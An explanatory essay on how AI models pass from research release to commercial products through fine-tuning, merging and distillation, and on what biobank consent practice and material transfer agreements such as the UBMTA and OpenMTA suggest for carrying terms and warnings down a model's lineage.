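# Governing Model Lineage from Research Release to Commercial Product

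## How research models become commercial products

Model lineage is the chain of models and datasets used to make an AI model. Most developers take a model that someone else has released, adapt it for their own purpose and often release the result, so a model that a university built for research can end up, several steps later, in a commercial product. Governing lineage means deciding what should happen to the original permissions, warnings and conditions as models are adapted and released again. Biomedicine has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because blood samples, cell lines and patient records that researchers collect for science also end up in commercial products. Hospitals and universities have developed consent forms, contracts and review boards to manage this.

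A language model consists mainly of its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers, usually billions of them, that it learns in training. During training, a computer feeds text through the model in small pieces called tokens and adjusts each weight so that the model predicts the next token a little better. The finished weights hold nearly everything the training produced, and anyone who has the file containing them can run or change the model. When a second model starts from those weights, the first is called its base model.

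Companies release models in several ways. Some keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a chatbot or programming interface, so users never hold the model itself. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. Gated models fall between the two, because users must accept conditions or give contact details before downloading the weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and found that gated models such as Meta's Llama series made up over 3.6% of downloads. Gating controls only the first download, after which the file can be copied like any other.

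### Ways of making one model from another

A plain copy of a model keeps every weight unchanged. Quantization, or compression to lower precision, rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular Hugging Face models, notes that quantized models are often smaller or faster and so may be easier to deploy and share. Few weights keep their exact original values, but the model is still recognisably the same. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) built a tool that looks for a model's ancestors by sampling its weights. On their scale, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, a 4-bit copy of the open model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

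An adapter is a small set of extra numbers that a developer trains while leaving the base model frozen. The adapter file contains none of the base's weights, yet it is useless without them. Its maker can also add the change into the base and publish the sum:

W_merged = W_base + ΔW

where ΔW is what the adapter contributes. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) did this repeatedly with a 7-billion-parameter coding model, expanding the compressed base, adding the adapter and compressing again, at a cost of roughly 0.1 to 0.3% rounding error per cycle. Someone who receives only the merged file gets one set of numbers, with no mark showing which part came from whom.

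Fine-tuning trains a model's existing weights further, usually on a small dataset, to change what the model does. Any weight may change, but most change very little. Earlier research that Bin Adil and Aamir build on found that ordinary fine-tuning barely shifts the overall direction of a base model's weights. Continued training is the same operation with far more data, often the kind of broad text used to train the base model. It changes the weights more, though the way their spread varies from layer to layer still tends to resemble the parent model's. There is no agreed boundary between fine-tuning and continued training, and both produce the child model by adjusting the parent's weights.

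A merge combines the weights of two or more models, most simply by averaging them. *modelDNA* describes every mainstream merging method as a weighted sum of the parents, or close to one. In an equal merge of two parents, each weight in the child is halfway between the corresponding weights in the parents. Both parents contribute to every part of the result, and neither survives intact. The parents are usually fine-tunes of the same base model, because averaging models that were trained separately tends to produce nonsense.

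Distillation is unusual because the child model takes on the parent's behaviour, sometimes including its faults, but none of its weights. A developer has one model produce text and trains another on it. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore treat distillation as undetectable by inspecting weights. Annotators for Longpre and colleagues counted a model as derived only if it took over another model's weights, so under their definition a distilled model has no parent. A definition based on what the child learned, and from where, would count the model as derived, so the choice of definition matters a great deal when drafting a licence or contract.

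### An invented lineage

In a hypothetical example, a university trains model A, which has 7 billion parameters, on 7 trillion tokens, using about 3×10^23 arithmetic operations. Some of the training text comes from the records of 30,000 people who gave samples and health data to a research biobank. The university releases A for non-commercial research.

Firm B continues training model A on another 2.8 trillion tokens, 40% as many as A was originally trained on. Start-up C fine-tunes A on 1 billion tokens, one seven-thousandth of the original training tokens. A hobbyist merges C's model with an unrelated one to make M. Finally, a company trains a smaller model, S, on M's outputs and sells a product that runs S.

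Drawn as a family tree, A stands at the top with two lines running down from it. One ends at B. The other runs through C to M, where a line from outside the family joins it, and then from M to S. Weights flow along every line except the last, which carries only text. (A merge across families is less typical than one between relatives, but it puts two sets of terms into a single file, and that does happen.)

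Three things should pass from each model in this tree to the models built from it. Provenance is the record of what each model was made from, by whom and on what terms. Without it, the company selling S cannot know that health records were used upstream. Permitted uses are the limits the university set, especially its ban on commercial use. Safety obligations include passing on the warnings and test results that came with A, and telling others when someone finds a flaw.

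A model's licence, metadata tags and model card (the page of documentation that accompanies it) are separate from its weights, and each new publisher writes them afresh. A hobbyist who adapts a model reads that model's page and may never see the page for the original model it came from. A company that uses the hobbyist's version then reads the hobbyist's page. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that licence terms often change between a parent model and the models derived from it. More than 60% of models on Hugging Face name no parent.

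### How LLaMA went commercial

The best-known case began in February 2023, when Meta AI announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, under a non-commercial research licence. Academics and certain others could apply for access, which Meta granted case by case. Demand was high, partly because Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat the much larger GPT-3 on most tests. Within a week, somebody had posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a BitTorrent download, according to iiab.live's encyclopedia entry *LLaMA*. The licence had not changed, but anyone could now get the weights without Meta's permission.

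Derivatives of LLaMA appeared within weeks of its release. In March 2023 a Stanford group released Alpaca, made by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 worked examples written by an OpenAI model. Alpaca was therefore a fine-tune of one company's model and a distillation of another's. The group ruled out commercial use because LLaMA's licence forbade it and OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its outputs to build competing models. Another university team, which built Vicuna, at first published only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's, so users needed the original weights to rebuild the model. This would have preserved Meta's control over who could use LLaMA if the weights had not already leaked.

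In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, a newly trained model family whose licence let most companies build commercial products on it. Only firms with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for separate terms. The original LLaMA weights, and all models derived from them, stayed under the research licence, so developers who wanted clear commercial permission had to start again from Llama 2. Vicuna's developers did this when they produced a new version based on Llama 2.

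### The scale of derivation

Deriving new models from released ones was the work of a handful of university groups in 2023 and is now routine. *Hugging Face报告* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news site's summary of Hugging Face's autumn survey, reports more than 3 million public models on Hugging Face at the end of November 2026. Over 170,000 of them derive from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

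Counts of derivative models depend heavily on which models are included. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026), a March survey, lists more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag is included. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August figure of 151,448, with 180 to 210 new derivatives appearing each day. Four months at that pace would bring the total to about 175,000, so the November number looks like the same count carried forward. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's own total was over 300,000, about twice Hugging Face's figure for that month.

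The depth of a model family tree matters as much as its width. Laufer and colleagues mapped 1.86 million models and describe in detail one modest family, IBM's Granite 3.1, which has 147 models over five generations. IBM's base model had eighteen direct children, of which thirteen were quantized (compressed) copies and five were fine-tunes. Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, had children of their own. Quantized copies mostly have no descendants, and long chains run through fine-tunes.

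Most models on Hugging Face are rarely downloaded. Using the site's internal logs for June 2020 to August 2025, Longpre and colleagues excluded every model with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed over half the models but only 2.4% of downloads. Trained annotators then established by hand how each of the 2,875 most popular models was made, since the site's own records often omit this. Weighted by downloads, 21% went to models derived by fine-tuning, 16% to those derived by continued training and 4% to those derived by quantization, while 7% went to models that had been through two or more rounds of modification. Merged models accounted for 1.3% of downloads in 2025, down from 3.8% in 2023. M is therefore rarer than C, but a governance scheme that could not handle it would be incomplete.

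The same study documents a layer of intermediaries who train no base models but convert, compress and repackage models trained by others. Three of these groups, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Many users therefore see the repackager's page and terms rather than the original developer's. The underlying training data has also become harder to inspect, with models that disclosed available training data falling from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025.

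All these figures cover only activity on Hugging Face. When the company in the example downloads M and trains S on its own servers, Hugging Face records one more download and no new derivative. Public data covers the step from public model to paid product less well than any other step. The evidence is limited to fragments, such as Hugging Face's remark that the start-up Thinking Machines built the model options of its product Tinker entirely on open weights.

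### Why biomedicine is a fair comparison, and where it fails

Model weights are hard to govern for the same reasons as human cells grown in culture. Both can be copied, so a laboratory can give them away and still have them, and each recipient can do the same. In 1951, doctors in Baltimore took cells from Henrietta Lacks without her consent. The cells spread to laboratories around the world, and companies went on to sell them. The commercial value of such material often appears years later, when the people who supplied the original are not involved in the negotiation. A custodian, the body that holds samples or data and decides who may use them, has to set terms before anyone knows what the material will be worth, and so does the university that releases A.

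Models do not inherit traits the way organisms do. Laufer and colleagues tested this by treating each model's metadata, such as its tags, licence and languages, as if it were DNA. If mutations were random, a child would resemble its parent more than its siblings. Instead, two fine-tunes of the same parent were more alike than either was to the parent, apparently because developers tend to change the same things in the same direction. A model's page is therefore weaker evidence of the model's origins than a genome is of a cell's.

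Cost is a more serious difference between cell lines and model weights. Keeping a cell line takes freezers, growth medium and trained staff, and sending it takes a courier, so somebody can ask for a signature at every transfer. Copying weights costs nothing, and around 200 new Qwen derivatives appear each day, too many for any office to review by hand as a university reviews requests for cells. Most transfers also have no identifiable sender who could ask for a signature.

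Biomedicine also has a laboratory between the person who holds the material and the person who uses it. A cell line helps a patient only after scientists, a manufacturer and usually a medicines regulator have worked on it, and each of them can check the paperwork. By contrast, someone who obtains a model can use it themselves the same afternoon. The 4-bit Mistral file that Bin Adil and Aamir tested, about the size of A, takes up 4.4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. Longpre and colleagues put the median downloaded model in 2025 at 406 million parameters, which is much smaller. The largest open models, such as the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, are an exception because they need machines that few individuals own. The companies that rent out those machines could do some of the checking that a laboratory does for cells.

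## Obtaining consent that covers later commercial use

The best time for a biobank to settle what companies may do with samples and records is when it recruits donors. Years later, some donors will have moved, died or lost the capacity to decide, and tracing the others is expensive. Biobanks can ask for permission in five main ways.

| Form of consent | What the participant agrees to | Who decides later uses | Cost of running it | How it treats companies |
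|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study-specific | One named project | The participant, whom staff ask again each time | High, because staff must trace everyone for every new project | They can take part only if that project's form covers them |
| Broad | A range of future research under stated oversight | The custodian and its committees | Low per participant, plus the cost of reviewing applications | Usually the same as universities, unless the custodian excludes them |
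| Tiered | The options the participant ticks at recruitment | The custodian, within those options | Moderate, because each record must carry its donor's choices | They can have a box of their own |
| Dynamic | A starting set of uses that the participant can change online | The participant, through a website or app | High, because the platform must run for decades | The participant can accept or refuse them project by project |
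| Meta-consent | Rules for how the biobank should ask about each kind of future use | The participant or the custodian, depending on the rule | High, because staff must sort every request by each person's rules | The participant can demand a fresh request for commercial projects only |

Broad consent is the most common of these consent models, according to Caulfield's *Biobanking Has a Consent Dilemma*. In *On the Complexities of Enabling Demonstrated Consent*, Alexiou, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) regard study-specific consent as ethically robust but often impractical for a collection that lasts decades. Broad consent is cheaper, but it can leave participants knowing too little about what researchers will do, so Alexiou and colleagues want custodians to keep informing people after recruitment. Dynamic consent gives participants more control, but some tire of exercising it. A tiered form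 can include a single question about companies, which takes participants much less effort, but the custodian must be able to keep each answer attached to each record, for instance with machine-readable consent codes.

Few biobanks seem to let donors decline commercial use. *Exploring how biobanks communicate the possibility of commercial access* (Samuel, Hardcastle and colleagues, 2022) examined the recruitment documents of 19 publicly funded European biobanks. Fifteen mentioned commercial use in some form, but the paper records a way for donors to decline it only at Amsterdam UMC. Sweden's LifeGene allowed no commercial researchers, and the remaining three did not mention access by companies. Generation Scotland was unusually frank, telling donors that its universities and funders had a financial interest in the results, that drug companies might be involved, that donors would receive nothing,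 and that some of any revenue would go back to the National Health Service and health research.

### The American rules

In the United States, the Common Rule covers federally supported research on people. Committees called institutional review boards (IRBs) approve the research and its consent forms. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), researchers must tell participants, "when appropriate", that their biospecimens (materials such as blood and tissue) may be used for commercial profit, even with names and other identifiers removed, and whether participants will share in that profit. The clause does not cover written records, so it does not require a hospital to give patients such a statement when it collects doctors' notes and later lets someone train a language model on them.

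A 2017 revision of the rule added broad consent as an option for storing and reusing identifiable samples and information. Researchers who choose it must describe the types of institution that might conduct future research, and describe the research itself well enough that a reasonable person would expect the consent to permit it. If they don't plan to give participants details of each study, they must say so and warn participants that they might have refused some of those studies. If someone declines broad consent, an IRB cannot later waive consent for the use of that person's identifiable samples or information.

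Institutions have easier options than broad consent. The University of Oregon's *Broad Consent* page says the university does not plan to use it, partly because investigators would need a sophisticated system to track participants' answers. Researchers there can instead seek study-specific consent, ask an IRB for a waiver or remove the identifiers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), the Common Rule does not cover research on material that can't readily be traced to individuals. The original consent form need only have mentioned that the material might be used this way. The same briefing treats as an open question whether the rule adequately protects people when researchers develop AI from their identifiable information, and notes concerns that AI is making supposedly anonymous material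 easier to re-identify.

### UK Biobank and the insurers

UK Biobank, a research database on half a million British volunteers, chose broad consent. By signing its *Consent Form* (2006), participants allowed the use of their records and samples for "health-related research purposes", gave up all rights to the samples, and accepted that they would not benefit financially if research led to a commercial treatment. UK Biobank's *Information Leaflet* (2010) says that approved researchers could include people in "commercial companies looking for new treatments", and that participants could not permit some types of research while refusing others. The *Further Information Leaflet* (2009) similarly refers to "pharmaceutical and other health-based companies".

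Both leaflets also contain a promise that insurers and employers would not receive "any individual's information, samples or test results". In November 2023 Das reported in the Observer, in *Health data donated for medical research shared with insurance firms*, that UK Biobank had provided data to insurance consultancies and technology firms several times between 2020 and 2023. One of them, ReMark International, wanted to build an algorithm to predict disease and death. Das also found an older promise, on UK Biobank's website until February 2006, that insurers would not get even anonymised data. There was no suggestion that insurers had used the data to make decisions about individual policies.

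UK Biobank replied that the website promise predated recruitment and that volunteers had received revised information when they joined. It argued that the promise in the leaflets concerned only information that could identify someone. Digital Health's *UK Biobank denies sharing health data without volunteers’ knowledge* (2023) reported that UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, called the article "extremely misleading". He argued that the data carried no identifiers, that participants had agreed to commercial research and that the insurers' projects were health research in the public interest.

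The leaflet can be read either way. UK Biobank had already promised that nobody outside the organisation would see identifiable information, so a separate promise about insurers adds little unless it covers anonymised data too. But the same sentence rules out access for police, relatives and lawyers, who would want to know about a particular person. An ordinary reader could easily have taken it to mean that insurers would get nothing. In 2002, a health minister told Parliament that commercial arrangements "will be explained to participants when their consent is sought" (Hansard, *HC Deb 25 June 2002 vol 387 cc851-2W*). UK Biobank did this reasonably well for drug companies and badly for insurers. The Dutch biobank Lifelines avoided the problem by telling participants that insurance companies could not have access.

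Metcalf and Sadowski argue in *Asserting the public interest in health data* that removing names does not prevent the main harm. An insurer can learn from biobank data which kinds of people are likely to fall ill, then charge more or refuse cover to people who never joined the biobank, and participants cannot consent for them. UK Biobank announced in its *Participant newsletter 2024/25* that it had stopped approving applications from insurance companies in January 2025. Its access committee made the decision after consulting participants and ethics advisers. The new policy applies to future applications, and data that researchers already have is covered by the contracts they signed.

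Barn (2025) makes a wider criticism in *Consent and its discontents*, arguing that UK Biobank explained health research almost entirely through examples of disease and treatment. Participants were therefore unlikely to foresee other uses, such as research on the genetics of cognitive ability. Companies later used that kind of research in tests that they claim can rank embryos by predicted intelligence. Model A reaches a product in much the same way, through people the custodian has never dealt with.

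Barn also points out that consent is not UK Biobank's legal basis for processing the data. British data protection law allows UK Biobank to rely instead on its legitimate interests and on the public interest in research. UK Biobank says in a privacy notice that it still keeps to the consent participants gave, but how useful that commitment is depends on how clearly the original consent was worded.

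### Withdrawing

UK Biobank participants who change their minds can choose from three levels of withdrawal. "No further contact" stops letters and calls, but UK Biobank keeps the data and continues to collect new health records. "No further access" also stops the collection of new records, but researchers can keep using what was already collected. "No further use" makes the person's data and samples unavailable to researchers, and UK Biobank destroys the samples. Very few people have withdrawn, according to UK Biobank. Our Future Health, another large British programme, offers partial and full withdrawal, which roughly match the last two levels (*How can I leave the programme?*).

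Even full withdrawal mostly affects future use. UK Biobank warned recruits that it might be unable to trace every leftover sample it had sent out and could not remove anyone's data from finished analyses. Melham, Moraia and colleagues (2014) observe in *The evolution of withdrawal* that the traditional right to leave a study at any time is limited in practice once samples and data are spread across research networks. Withdrawing from a trained model is harder still, because its weights contain no separate record for the person who left. Barn adds that people who have died or lost mental capacity cannot withdraw. UK Biobank's participants, recruited at ages 40 to 69, agreed to continued use in both cases. None of the three levels of withdrawal lets someone stay in the study but exclude companies.

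### Five cases

When consent is inadequate, courts have been more willing to protect a patient's right to information than to treat the patient as an owner. In 1976, doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, removed John Moore's spleen to treat leukaemia. Moore's doctor developed a valuable cell line from it without telling him. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the state's supreme court rejected Moore's claim that the doctor and university had taken his property, but allowed him to sue the doctor for failing to disclose his research and financial interests before obtaining consent.

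Participants fared worse in *Washington University v. Catalona* (2007). William Catalona, a prostate surgeon, was moving to another university, and about 6,000 patients signed forms asking for their samples to go with him. A federal appeals court held that the patients had given the samples to Washington University as gifts, so they could stop taking part but could not choose who kept the samples. Healthcare Law Insights, a legal blog, cites both cases to warn that participants can sue over unauthorised uses. They can, but a claim that researchers failed to disclose something looks much stronger than a claim of ownership. UK Biobank's participants signed away all rights to their samples, so they would probably have the same difficulty claiming ownership as Catalona's patients.

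The Havasupai, a Native American tribe in Arizona, gave blood to researchers from Arizona State University in the early 1990s. Members understood that the project was about diabetes. The consent form referred more broadly to behavioural and medical disorders, and researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations. In 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the samples. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the form covered the later studies. The settlement also shows that broad wording helps little when the people signing have heard a narrower explanation.

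Henrietta Lacks never consented to the use of her cells. In 2021 her estate sued Thermo Fisher Scientific, which sells products made with them, for unjust enrichment, alleging that it had profited unfairly at her expense. The company settled in August 2023 on confidential terms, and the estate later sued other firms, including Ultragenyx and Novartis. This kind of claim could matter for AI models because it targets a company far down the chain that had no direct dealings with the patient. Because the Thermo Fisher case settled, it set no precedent on whether such a claim can win.

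The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, holding data on about 15 million customers. The drug company Regeneron won the first auction with a bid of $256 million, but the TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, then outbid it at $305 million and completed the purchase in July. More than two dozen states had gone to court, arguing that 23andMe needed customers' express consent to sell their genetic data. TTAM promised to honour the existing privacy policies. Customers could delete their data before the sale went through, but they had no say in whether a drug company or a non-profit would hold it. People who give broad consent are trusting a particular institution, so a consent form should explain what will happen to their data if that institution is sold or closes.

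### What people accept

Most people are willing to share health data with companies, but more are willing to share it with universities. Kaufman and colleagues (2009) surveyed 4,659 American adults for *Public Opinion about the Importance of Privacy in Biobank Research* and found that 92% would let academic researchers use their data and 75% would let industry researchers do so. Forty-eight percent preferred to consent once to all research approved by an oversight panel, while 42% preferred to decide on each project.

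Those preferences may have little effect on whether people join. *Public Attitudes toward Consent and Data Sharing in Biobank Research* (Sanderson et al., 2017) reports an experiment in which 13,000 patients of 11 American healthcare systems each read one of three descriptions of an imaginary biobank. One offered tiered consent with controlled data sharing, and the others offered broad consent with either controlled or open sharing. About 66% said they would take part, with no significant difference between the groups. But only 16% of the people invited completed the survey, and those who didn't may well be less willing to join a biobank.

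Willingness also means less if people do not take in what they agree to. A Canadian hospital survey, *Incorporating biobanking into the future of healthcare*, asked biobank participants what they remembered from their consent discussion. While 87% recalled that they were donating biological material, only 20% recalled that for-profit drug companies might use it. Yet 78% felt the discussion had helped them understand enough. Research reviewed by Metcalf and Sadowski suggests that the British public tolerates commercial access mainly when it clearly benefits many people, such as through a new drug. People who agree to use by "commercial companies" in general may therefore not accept use by every kind of company.

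### Would an older form cover model A?

Healthcare Law Insights claims that older consent forms almost never authorise AI analysis or commercial drug development. It gives no count of forms, and it argues partly that consent under the Common Rule must be "specific", which overlooks the rule's broad-consent option. Whether an older form covers these uses depends on its wording and on what the university did.

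Suppose the 30,000 participants whose records were used to train model A joined their biobank in 2008 on the same terms as UK Biobank's volunteers. If the university trained A to study disease, their consent probably covers the training, because the form did not restrict researchers to particular methods and UK Biobank had warned that nobody could predict every use. But if the university wanted a general-purpose model and included the records to improve its medical vocabulary, it is hard to call the training "health-related research".

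Releasing A is harder to justify than training it. UK Biobank required researchers to publish their results, and the university could argue that A is a result. But participants read that their information would go only to approved researchers. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text, and if A can do that, anyone who downloads it could obtain fragments of the records without approval. Selling S is even harder to reconcile with what participants read, because the company that sells it is not an approved researcher and may have no connection with health. Whether their consent applies to S depends on whether a model inherits the conditions on its training data.

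A different consent form would change the result. Consent to a single diabetes study would not cover A. In the United States, the Common Rule would not apply to the training if the university removed the identifiers, so the rule would not require consent, but it is difficult to remove every identifying detail from free-text medical notes. With a tiered form, the university would have to leave out everyone who had refused commercial use, which would be about 7,500 of the 30,000 people if they refused at the rate Kaufman's figures imply. Losing a quarter of the records would matter, but the university could still use those records in studies that do not end in a public release.

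### Is broad consent with oversight enough?

Supporters of broad consent argue that nobody recruiting volunteers in 2006 could have described the research of 2026, whereas a committee can examine each proposal when it arrives. On this view, participants agree to a way of making decisions, and the custodian can respond to new concerns without writing to half a million people. UK Biobank's reversal on insurers is an example. *The research relationship* (Thompson, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) examines participants' views of consent at UK Biobank, which is among the authors' affiliations. Participants saw their consent as the start of a continuing relationship, and the authors conclude that maintaining that relationship matters more than the exact wording of the original form.

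Critics reply that the oversight is often weaker than participants assume. UK Biobank's committees had allowed insurers access and changed course only after a newspaper investigation. Barn notes that an in-house ethics committee has replaced the independent council described to participants when they joined. The right to withdraw is little help to people who do not follow the list of projects, which UK Biobank publishes only after approving them. Caulfield adds that some legal scholars doubt that broad consent meets the legal standard in certain countries. BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* describes UK Biobank's reputation as tarnished by a series of scandals. In 2026 UK Biobank stopped taking applications for new projects while it restored access for existing ones, and aimed to reopen applications late in the year.

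The supporters have the better case for research that stays within a custodian's control, as long as the custodian names the kinds of company it will admit and lets people refuse them. Their case is much weaker for a model that anyone can download. Participants would be relying on oversight that ends on the day of release, because a committee can review the university's plan to train A but not what firm B, start-up C or the hobbyist does with the weights.

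The consent form therefore has to cover the release itself. A biobank recruiting today could tell people that researchers may train AI models on their records and publish the models, that companies may build products from them, and that nobody may be able to recall them. It could ask for consent to this in a separate box, so that people who object can still contribute to ordinary medical research.

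## Transferring biological materials on terms that reach derivatives

A donor's consent limits what a biobank may do with samples, but the laboratory that receives them next has made no promise to the donor. The biobank therefore needs a contract with that laboratory, usually a material transfer agreement (MTA). Derivatives are the hardest part of an MTA to write because biologists often grow more of the material they receive, take parts out of it, build it into other organisms and use it to discover things that contain none of it. The contract has to specify which of these results the original terms still cover.

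The best-known attempt is the Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement (UBMTA), which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) published in March 1995 for transfers between non-profit institutions. It saves lawyers' time. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, an institution signs the master agreement once and an association of university technology managers keeps the signed copy. Each transfer then needs only a short letter naming the material and the two organisations.

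### What the 1995 agreement covers

Addgene, a non-profit that distributes DNA to laboratories, publishes the full text of the *Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement*. The agreement divides what a recipient might hold or make into five classes, each with a rough counterpart in the invented lineage.

| Class | What it covers | Who owns it | Who may get it from the recipient | Nearest counterpart |
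|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original material | Whatever the provider sends | The provider | Nobody, unless the provider consents | Model A |
| Progeny | Unmodified descendants, such as cells grown from the original cells | The provider | Nobody, unless the provider consents | An exact copy of A |
| Unmodified derivatives | Unaltered working parts of the original, and products it expresses, such as a protein made from supplied DNA | The provider | Nobody, unless the provider consents | Possibly text that A generates |
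| Modifications | New substances that contain or incorporate the material | The recipient, except for the provider's material inside | Non-profits, for research and teaching; companies only if the provider consents | B, C and M |
| Other substances | Things the recipient makes by using the material that contain none of it | The recipient | Anyone | S |

Original material, progeny and unmodified derivatives all count as "the material". The recipient may use the material only for teaching and academic research, in one scientist's laboratory, and needs written consent to share it even with a colleague at the same institution. Using it in human subjects also requires consent. If an outside scientist asks for a sample, the recipient must refer the request to the provider.

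A modified material has two owners. If a laboratory breeds a mouse that carries a borrowed gene, the laboratory owns the mouse, but the provider still owns the gene. The laboratory can give the mouse to another university for research if that university accepts terms that protect the provider at least as well as the original ones. This requirement is a flow-down term, which each recipient must impose on the next.

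The definition of commercial purposes covers any transfer of the material or a modification to a for-profit organisation, even as a gift. It also covers anyone's use of either to do contract research, screen collections of chemical compounds or make products for general sale. Company funding alone does not make university research commercial.

A recipient with commercial plans must first negotiate a licence with the provider in good faith. The provider can refuse, or grant an exclusive licence to somebody else, so the clause gives it a veto and guarantees the recipient little more than a negotiation. However, the recipient may patent its own modifications, as long as it tells the provider, and license those patents to companies. A company that wants the mouse carrying the provider's gene may then need permission from both sides.

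The agreement can end when the research is finished, on an agreed date, or on 30 days' notice from either side. The recipient must then stop using the material and return or destroy the remainder if the provider asks. The recipient may either destroy any modifications or keep them and stay bound by the agreement. A laboratory that spent three years breeding its mouse can therefore keep the animal if the provider ends the agreement, but it still needs the provider's consent for commercial use. Termination does not affect other substances.

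The agreement also ends if the material becomes generally available from third parties, for example through a catalogue or public depository. The recipient then has to follow only the least restrictive terms on offer. This clause is reasonable for a cell line, but copying it into a model licence would be a serious mistake. Anyone can upload a copy of A under looser terms, and every earlier recipient could then claim those terms. A leak like LLaMA's might have the same effect, although a court might well decide that the drafters did not mean to include leaks.

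### Where the models fit, and where they don't

Firm B and start-up C are companies, so the university could not have sent them model A under the UBMTA, and they would have needed a separate licence. Its classes are still useful for testing which models a contract written in these terms would cover.

C looks like a modification if a fine-tuned model can be said to "contain" the original. A transferred gene stays intact inside a mouse, where a technician can find it, but fine-tuning overwrites A's weights. C equals A plus a change, but so does any other model of the same shape, even an unrelated one. The description is meaningful for C only because the change is small. The case for calling B a modification is weaker, since B received 2,800 times as much further training as C. The UBMTA sets no limit on how much a modification can change before it no longer contains the material.

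It also doesn't set a minimum share. M is a modification whether A's descendant supplied half of the merge or a tenth. If the developer of M's other parent used similar terms, they could make the same claim, and anyone who wanted to sell M would need permission from both.

Adapters create a loophole. If C had published only its adapter, it would have counted as one of the other substances, which anyone may distribute, even though the adapter is useless without A.

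S most resembles the class that the UBMTA leaves free, because it took only text from M and none of A's weights. The company would own S and could sell it without asking the university. The same is true of a drug discovered by testing compounds on a borrowed cell line, because the drug contains none of the cells, even if it could not have been discovered without them.

The university could reply that M's text resembles a protein expressed by supplied DNA, and that the provider owns such a protein. S would then be a modification that incorporates the provider's material. This argument is doubtful for two reasons. The UBMTA covers products expressed by the original material, but the text came from M, which is only partly descended from A. The university would also have to show that a model incorporates its training text, even though most of that text cannot be recovered from the weights.

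A better argument is that using a modification to make products for general sale is itself a commercial purpose, just as screening compounds is. A company that held M under the UBMTA would therefore have had to negotiate before using it to generate any training text, even though it could sell the finished S freely. But the company in the example downloaded M from a hobbyist's page without signing an agreement.

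### Reach-through claims

A provider of biological material can make a reach-through claim, which is a demand to own, license or collect royalties on a later discovery that contains none of that material. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the OncoMouse, a mouse engineered to develop cancer, and sought a share of revenue from products that researchers found by using the mouse.

Heller and Eisenberg set out both sides of the dispute in *Can Patents Deter Innovation?* (1998). A reach-through royalty lets a laboratory with little money use an expensive tool now and pay only if the research produces something valuable. But modern research uses many tools, and the claims add up. If a drug depended on ten tools and each carried a 2% royalty, its maker would owe a fifth of the drug's revenue. Some of the claims may also conflict, for instance if two providers each demand an exclusive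 licence to the same discovery.

The NIH sided largely with the critics. In the late 1990s it negotiated easier terms with DuPont for academic users of the company's engineered mice, and in its 1999 guidelines it called reach-through rights inappropriate when research tools made with NIH money pass between its grant-holders. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) studied the effect of the DuPont deals by comparing papers on the affected mice with papers on other engineered mice. Follow-on research increased, and much of the increase came from new lines of work. The deals relaxed several restrictions at once, so the study does not show how much of the effect came from dropping reach-through claims.

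Patent law gives little help to a provider who has no contract. In *Bayer v. Housey* (2003), an American appeals court held that a drug was not "made by" a patented screening method merely because the method had helped to find it. A contract can cover drugs found this way, but it binds only the people who agreed to it.

For models, a restriction on use seems easier to defend than a claim on revenue. The university can reasonably ask for a say before someone uses A or its descendants to train a commercial product. If it instead demanded a percentage of the revenue from S, the developer of M's other parent could demand the same, as could the developer of any model that had supplied training text to any of M's ancestors.

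### Open terms and closed terms

Under BioBricks Foundation's *The Open Material Transfer Agreement* (OpenMTA), the provider gives up most control in return for speed. The agreement has the same classes of material as the UBMTA but lets the recipient use the material for any lawful purpose, including commercial ones, and pass on everything, including modifications, without asking. The provider can request an acknowledgement in publications and notice of any onward transfer.

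The recipient has no duty to impose those requests on anyone else, so they can be lost at the next transfer. The notice requirement covers only the material, which by definition excludes modifications. If the university released A on these terms, firm B would have to report passing on an exact copy of A but could publish its own model without telling anyone. The OpenMTA suits a provider who wants its material used widely, but it would do almost nothing to pass a warning from A to S.

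At the other extreme, the version of UK Biobank's *Material Transfer Agreement* (2022) for data-only projects is non-negotiable. Researchers may use the data for one approved project and may not share, sell or give it to any unauthorised third party. They can hire an outside firm for specific computing tasks if it accepts equivalent restrictions, but they are responsible for its mistakes. According to UK Biobank's *Access Procedures* (2022), companies and universities sign the same contract.

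The terms become much looser once research produces something new. UK Biobank claims no rights in researchers' inventions, except that its access procedures reserve a claim where someone uses an invention to restrict health research or health care unreasonably. A company can patent a drug developed with the data, but it cannot patent the underlying data linking genes to traits or use its patents to stop other approved researchers from working with its results. UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* adds separate guidance for models trained on participants' data.

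UK Biobank wants knowledge in return. Researchers must report every year and try to publish within six months of finishing. Within six months of publication, they must hand over the data and methods behind their findings so that others can reproduce the work. UK Biobank may then distribute what it receives. A similar term for A might require anyone who fine-tunes it to send their safety test results back to the university. This would help everyone else building on A and take little effort.

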